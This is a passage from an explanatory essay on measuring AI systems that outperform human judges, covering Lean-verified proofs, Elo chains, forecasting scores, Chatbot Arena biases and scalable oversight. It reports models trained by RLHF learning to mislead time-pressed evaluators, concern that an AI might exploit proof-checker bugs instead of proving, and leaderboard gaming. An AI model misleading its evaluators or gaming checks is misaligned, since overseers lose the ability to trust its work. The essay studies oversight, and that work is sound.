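Problems this hard can fail to separate systems, just as saturated ones do, since the four models that scored zero may differ a good deal in mathematical ability. Epoch AI also recommends optimization tasks, such as making a numerical program run faster. These have less of this problem because a weak system gets some credit for small improvements, and a strong system can keep raising its score beyond the human baseline.

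The scores may also understate what the models can do, because a correct argument gets no credit until the model has written it in Lean. In an extreme case described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result missing from Lean's library.

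### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The release consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper, as Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. Reading one line of the code every five seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would take almost twelve years.

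The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same result. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had also accepted the proof. One of them checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

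The part that people had to read was very short. Mathlib, Lean's main library, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Experts had examined the statement before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement.

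This still requires trusting the checkers themselves. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen a system do this without being asked. A bug in one checker is unlikely to be in all the others, so the communities ran several, including one with a formal proof of its own correctness.

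On November 25, a version of only 76,000 lines appeared, which would take less than three working weeks to read at five seconds a line. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that computer checks confirmed both versions.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If the formal version omits "positive", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ refutes it, and Lean will accept the refutation. Other errors are less obvious. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an Erdős problem about the "density" of a set that doesn't specify which kind of density. An AI system disproved one reading and proved another, and a third is still open.

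Checking formal statements takes time, even when many proofs are released at once. In October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, and 42% of the problems came with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Comparing two short statements requires much less ability than finding the proof, so people can probably keep doing it for systems far better at mathematics than they are. It would become harder if the systems also invented the concepts in the statements, because people would have to understand those concepts first.

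People also decide which problems matter. Bloom calls his selection "a very personal and subjective judgement". In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) instead ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in titles and abstracts, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. This method needs no panel of experts, but it measures what mathematicians have found worth writing about, so it would miss an important question that only an AI system had produced.

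A valid proof can also be badly written. In First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems, thirty experts graded proofs written in ordinary prose. GPT-6 Astra got 7 of 10 problems right, but the experts found its citations adequate in only 4 of its 10 solutions. Most work outside mathematics and programming has no easy check. For example, no program can establish that a history book is fair or that a company's strategy is sound.

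### Opponents

A stronger opponent makes a test harder without anyone having to write new questions. The usual scale for contests is the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised it for chess players. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give an expected score of 50%. If A is 400 points ahead, the exponent is −1 and E is 1/1.1, or 91%. At 800 points, the exponent is −2 and E is 1/1.01, or 99%. Players gain rating points when they score above their expected score and lose them when they score below it.

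Magnus Carlsen reached a rating of 2882 in 2014, and the best engines are now rated several hundred points higher on engine rating lists. Games against Carlsen would measure the gap poorly. If it were 800 points, he could expect to score about one point in 100 games, and if he scored none, nobody could tell whether the gap was 800 points or 1,200.

Testers use a chain of games to rate engines that are too strong for human opponents. Suppose one engine scores 91% against the world champion, and a second engine scores 91% against the first. In the Elo system, a 91% score corresponds to a lead of about 400 points, so the second engine is rated about 800 points above the champion. The Elo formula predicts that it would score 99% against the champion, even though the two have never played. Testers can keep extending the chain as long as each new engine plays opponents that sometimes beat or draw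 with it.

Frequent draws shrink the rating gaps between chess engines. An engine that wins 10 games out of 100 against a rival and draws the other 90 scores 55%, which gives it a lead of only 35 points. Strong engines draw most of their games from the normal starting position, so organizers often start them from unbalanced positions and let each engine play both sides. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, chess has a ceiling too, since even a perfect engine could not beat another that never makes a losing mistake.

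Elo ratings are also relative, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change any predicted result. Engine lists now rely almost entirely on games between engines, so their ratings are only loosely tied to human ratings. Giving each player a single rating assumes that their strength is consistent from one opponent to the next, and that assumption can be badly wrong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by luring it into a particular kind of blunder. Human amateurs could easily beat the program they trained.

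The rating also applies to only one game. A chess engine's rating of 3,600 doesn't measure its ability at Go or any other task. AI systems could compete at other tasks, but most tasks have no rules that determine a winner. Chatbot leaderboards instead apply similar formulas to people's votes, so the scoring again depends on human judgment.

### Events

Forecasting questions about the future have no answer key at the time of the test, so none can leak into a model's training data. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

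If an event's true chance is q and a forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is luck, which no forecaster can remove, and the second is the penalty for misjudging the probability. If the true probability is 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.7 can expect a score of 0.21 and one who says 0.6 can expect 0.22, so the better forecaster's score is lower by 0.01 on average.

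On any single question, luck affects the difference in scores much more than this lead does. If the event happens, the better forecaster wins by 0.07, and if it doesn't, the same forecaster loses by 0.13. The standard deviation of the difference is about 0.092, so over n independent questions the standard error of the average is 0.092/√n, and the lead of 0.01 reaches two standard errors at about 340 questions. Halving the difference between the forecasts quadruples this number, so telling 0.70 from 0.65 takes about 1,340 questions. Telling 0.70 from 0.69 takes about 34,000. Human ability doesn't cap forecasting scores, but as two systems approach the best possible forecast, telling them apart takes more questions than anyone is likely to ask.

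The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly tests AI systems on new questions about topics such as economic data and armed conflicts. It compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the institute reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. That gap is twice the one in the example above. From the trend in the models' scores, the institute estimated that models would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

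AI has already overtaken experts at predicting the paths of hurricanes. Forecasters predict where a storm's center will be several days ahead, and the error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, September 2026) compared Google DeepMind's model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to September 6. The model's forecasts of storms' paths were better, by up to 30% at five days, and its forecasts of their strength were about as good. The Hurricane Center's forecasters had AI models among their own tools, so this was a demanding human baseline. But the comparison covers a limited number of storms from part of one season, and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to be wrong together, so the evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests.

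People still use satellites and aircraft to measure where each storm went, but locating a hurricane is far easier than predicting its position five days earlier. The drawback is that a forecast can't be scored until the event happens. That takes less than a week for a hurricane forecast, but a forecast about the climate in 2050 has to wait until then.

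## Human judges of work they could not produce

A legal memo or a business plan has no proof checker or opponent to test it, and later events may never show whether it was any good, so somebody has to read it and form an opinion. People can often judge work they couldn't have done themselves. Diners, for example, can recognize good food without being able to cook it. But a patient may not be able to tell a correct diagnosis from one that merely sounds confident.

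### Chatbot Arena

The best-known test based on such opinions is Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers opened in 2023. The company that runs it renamed itself Arena in January 2026. A visitor types any request, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad", and only then learns which models wrote them. The site rates each model by fitting the Elo formula to all the votes at once.

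Anyone who visits the site can vote. The site distinguishes voters only by network address, so nobody knows how many understand the subject they ask about. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) analyzed the first 240,000 votes and found that the voters agreed well with expert raters. But the models of that time probably made mistakes that were easier to spot than those of newer models.

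Asking judges to choose between two answers can reveal improvement that grades would hide if the judges' standards rose. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes, from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that never changed. In fourteen pairs that met often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The voters had become harder to please, but the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat in 2024. Across the whole site, the average model of August 2024 had an expected score of 78% against the average model of May 2023. A satisfaction survey would have missed this improvement, since about a fifth of votes were "both are bad" in both months.

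### When voters can't tell which answer is better

Suppose one model gives the better answer in 90% of pairs. If voters could always tell which answer was better, that model would win 90% of the votes and lead by 400 × log₁₀(0.9/0.1), or about 380 Elo points. Now suppose voters can tell only one time in five and otherwise guess. The better model then wins 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58% of the votes, and its measured lead falls to about 56 points.

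With these voters, even a model that always gave the better answer would win only 60% of the votes and lead by 70 points. A model that gave the better answer nine times in ten would have a lead only 14 points smaller.

Enough votes can still rank the models correctly. A 58% share differs from 50% by two standard errors after about 150 votes. If voters could tell which model was better only one time in fifty, the better model would win 50.8% of votes, and about 15,600 votes would be needed for the same certainty. The site recorded 1.8 million votes in its first sixteen months, so it could collect that many for the most important comparisons.

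This works only if the guesses favor neither model. Suppose the weaker model writes more attractively, and voters who can't tell which answer is better choose the attractive one 60% of the time. The better model then wins 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50% of the votes, so the two models tie. If those voters choose the attractive answer 65% of the time, the weaker model leads by about 28 rating points, and more votes only make the wrong order look more certain. Even when guesses are unbiased, the models will tie however many people vote if the better model's advantage lies entirely in specialist questions that no voter can judge.

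### Style and selective submission

There is good evidence that the guesses are biased. In August 2024, the site's operators asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) found that the ranking changed after correcting for answer length and for formatting such as headings and lists. The correction adds these features to the rating formula as extra variables, so a model gets no credit for votes that they explain. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the correction to emoji and emotional tone. Such corrections cover only the features that someone has thought to measure, and they can also penalize an answer that is longer because it contains more useful material.

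Factual errors are harder to correct for. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. In July 2026, Arena added an optional ranking that gives accuracy a weight of 25%. AI agents extract the factual claims from an answer, search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. After labeling more than 2 million claims, the operators found only a weak correlation between accuracy and voters' preferences. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on accuracy increased. The method helps with published facts, but a web search can't confirm a new discovery.

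The operators have also tried to find better voters. Arena Expert, which they launched in November 2025, uses only the hardest prompts from expert users, and LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* calls it a great way to differentiate between leading models. In the example above, this raises the share of pairs that voters can judge, but only up to the share that experts can judge.

Developers can also choose which models the voters rate. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that a few large companies had privately tested several versions of a model on the site and published only their preferred version's score. One company had tested 27. In a simulation, picking the best of ten versions raised the score by about 100 points. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores and that any developer may test several versions. It estimated that luck adds about 11 points after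 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain shrinks as new votes arrive.

The operators are probably right about luck. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The operators' reply gives 95% intervals of roughly ±18 to ±27 points for two scores, which implies a standard deviation of 9 to 14 points, so the best of ten identical models would gain about 14 to 21 points. A gain of 100 points would require large, real differences in how much voters like the versions.

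A developer can raise a model's score by making its answers more attractive, and such a gain need not reflect greater ability. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model that it had customized "to optimize for human preference", according to a statement by the leaderboard's operators that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes. The operators argue that any large gain must come from a substantial improvement in the model, but this assumes that voters can reliably tell which answer is better. The operators promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, they would mark its score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. New votes would not remove a gain that came from more attractive answers. Willison objected that the operators' first response to the paper had skipped its main point, that developers could pick the best score and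 hide the rest.

### Sandwiching, critique and debate

Researchers who study scalable oversight look for ways to help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra argued that researchers could start practicing this immediately, because language models already seemed to know more than most of their users about subjects such as medicine.

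Her design became known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than one group of people but worse than a group of experts. The less able group uses the method being tested to get good answers from the model or to judge its work. The experts take no part until the end, when researchers use their answers to assess how well the method worked. Because the test relies on experts who know the answer, it can't show directly that the method would work on a model that exceeds them.

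Early results were encouraging. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) asked non-experts to answer exam questions while chatting with an unreliable model. The participants scored roughly ten percentage points higher than the model alone, and also beat their own unaided scores. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) gave people critiques written by a model, which helped them find about 50% more flaws in summaries. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that OpenAI had trained to criticize computer code. Reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors, but its critiques also described bugs that did not exist.

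In a debate, two AI systems defend different answers and a less able judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018), in the hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie. Most experiments have used questions about a long text that the debaters can read and the judge can't. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help human judges. Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got better results with longer debates between people. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they consulted a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker AI judges were right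 76% of the time, compared with 48%.

Hiding a text from the judge is a poor substitute for a gap in ability, because the judge can settle much of the dispute by checking quotations. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested debates in which the judge had the same information as the debaters but was a weaker model. On these tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

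In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues measured how oversight declines as the gap in ability widens, using four games in which a weaker AI model supervises a stronger one. With a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, the supervisor succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game but only 10.0% when it had to find a backdoor in code. These percentages depend on the rules of each game, so they don't predict how well people would do, but the choice of task clearly matters a lot.

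Training can also turn a judge's honest mistakes into a consistent bias, in which case collecting more votes makes the result worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to win the approval of evaluators who had only a few minutes per answer. The models became more convincing but no more accurate. Evaluators' rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming tasks.

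### Critique-resilient benchmarking

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns critique and debate into a benchmark. An answer counts as correct "if no adversary has convincingly proved otherwise", so the test needs no answer key. Human judges rule only on individual alleged errors, because someone who couldn't check a 50-page proof may still be able to check whether one step follows from the one before.

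One model writes a mathematics question and answers it. A second model, which will have to answer the same question, can first challenge both the question and the answer. If it shows that the question is ambiguous or the answer is wrong, the question is discarded. Otherwise the second model submits its own answer, and the first must accept it or identify a specific error, for example by giving a counterexample to one of its claims. The two models argue for up to five turns each, and then the remaining models vote on whether the error is real. If the vote is unanimous, the verdict stands. Otherwise a person judges the claim.

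In one example, an answer called a mathematical norm, which is a measure of size, by the name of a different norm. The critic pointed this out, and the defender, the model that wrote the answer, conceded. Five of the six judges upheld the criticism. The sixth, GPT-3.5, ruled for the defender while explaining that the criticism was valid.

The probability that an answer survives is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β − α − δ)))

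where β is the answering model's strength, α is the author's strength at writing hard questions and catching errors, and δ is the extra difficulty of the particular question. The researchers estimate all three from the results, so nobody has to decide in advance how hard a question is.

The trial used eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352, and the other seven models attempted each question. The human judges had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science, and together spent about 90 hours on the work. The models' ratings as answerers had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with their scores on three mathematics contests. When Marro and colleagues replaced the human judges with each of the eight models in turn, including the weakest, the rankings hardly changed, with correlations of 0.98 to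 1.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. In the contests, four of the models scored between 82% and 98% and the other four between 1% and 28%. A method that separated the strong four from the weak four but ordered the models within each group at random would have an average rank correlation of 0.76. The comparison with weak judges has a similar problem. People ruled only on claims that the model judges had not settled unanimously, and with the models so far apart, quite different verdicts on those claims might leave the ranking much the same.

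The researchers also used GPT-5.4, a stronger model, to check the critics. It agreed with 95% of GPT-3.5's critiques, although GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly. They conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. But the published agreement rates and F1 scores, a second measure of accuracy, are consistent with each other only if almost all the agreements involved the same verdict. A critic that gave this verdict every time would have done about as well, so the figures don't show that weak models can tell real errors from imagined ones.

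A surviving answer may still be wrong, because the critics may have missed the error. GPT-5.4 compared 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question and found that 4.2% contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. For pairs from the four strongest models, the rate was at most 0.4%. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer wrong answers survive as models improve. It could also mean that the strong models, trained on much the same material, make the same mistakes.

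Agreement with contests that people wrote can't show that the ratings remain valid beyond such contests. The method also limits how large a gap it can measure, because a question counts only if its author's answer survives criticism. A model far better than the rest can write questions that defeat them, but none of them can write a question that shows how much better it is. The method also requires work in which mistakes can be located, and a dull novel or an unwise policy may contain no single step that anyone can prove wrong.

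### Judging how a model reached a correct answer

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines whether differences in how models solve tasks can predict how they would do on harder ones. Two models may both solve a task, but one may do it directly while the other tries several wrong approaches first. The transcripts, which are the full records of the models' work, show these differences, but scores on saturated benchmarks normally leave them out.

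The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group to predict the abilities of the next. A task counted as saturated if the three best models of the earlier group all solved it. An AI judge saw only transcripts in which a model had solved one of these tasks, and compared them in pairs. The researchers used its verdicts to predict each new model's ability, then measured that ability on the remaining, harder tasks.

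Across 16 models released in late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. That is a 5.3-fold reduction, but in unsquared units the typical error fell only from about 1.2 to 0.5. The baseline was also easy to beat because it assumed no progress, giving every new model the average ability of the previous group. As with the votes on Chatbot Arena, comparisons worked better than having the judge score one transcript at a time, which gave a mean squared error of 1.01.

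The method failed when models began writing out long chains of thought before answering. Judges from late 2024 rated the mathematical ability of these first reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts roughly halved the squared error, so the unfamiliar text explained only part of the error. In mathematics and science, the method did no better than the baseline in four of the ten periods tested. It was more reliable in programming and cybersecurity.

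Its errors did not grow as the new models outperformed the strongest earlier one by wider margins, which is encouraging for testing systems that are better than their judges. But the harder tasks used to measure the models' true abilities were ordinary benchmark items, such as questions from GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, so the researchers could check the predictions only within the range of ability those items can measure.
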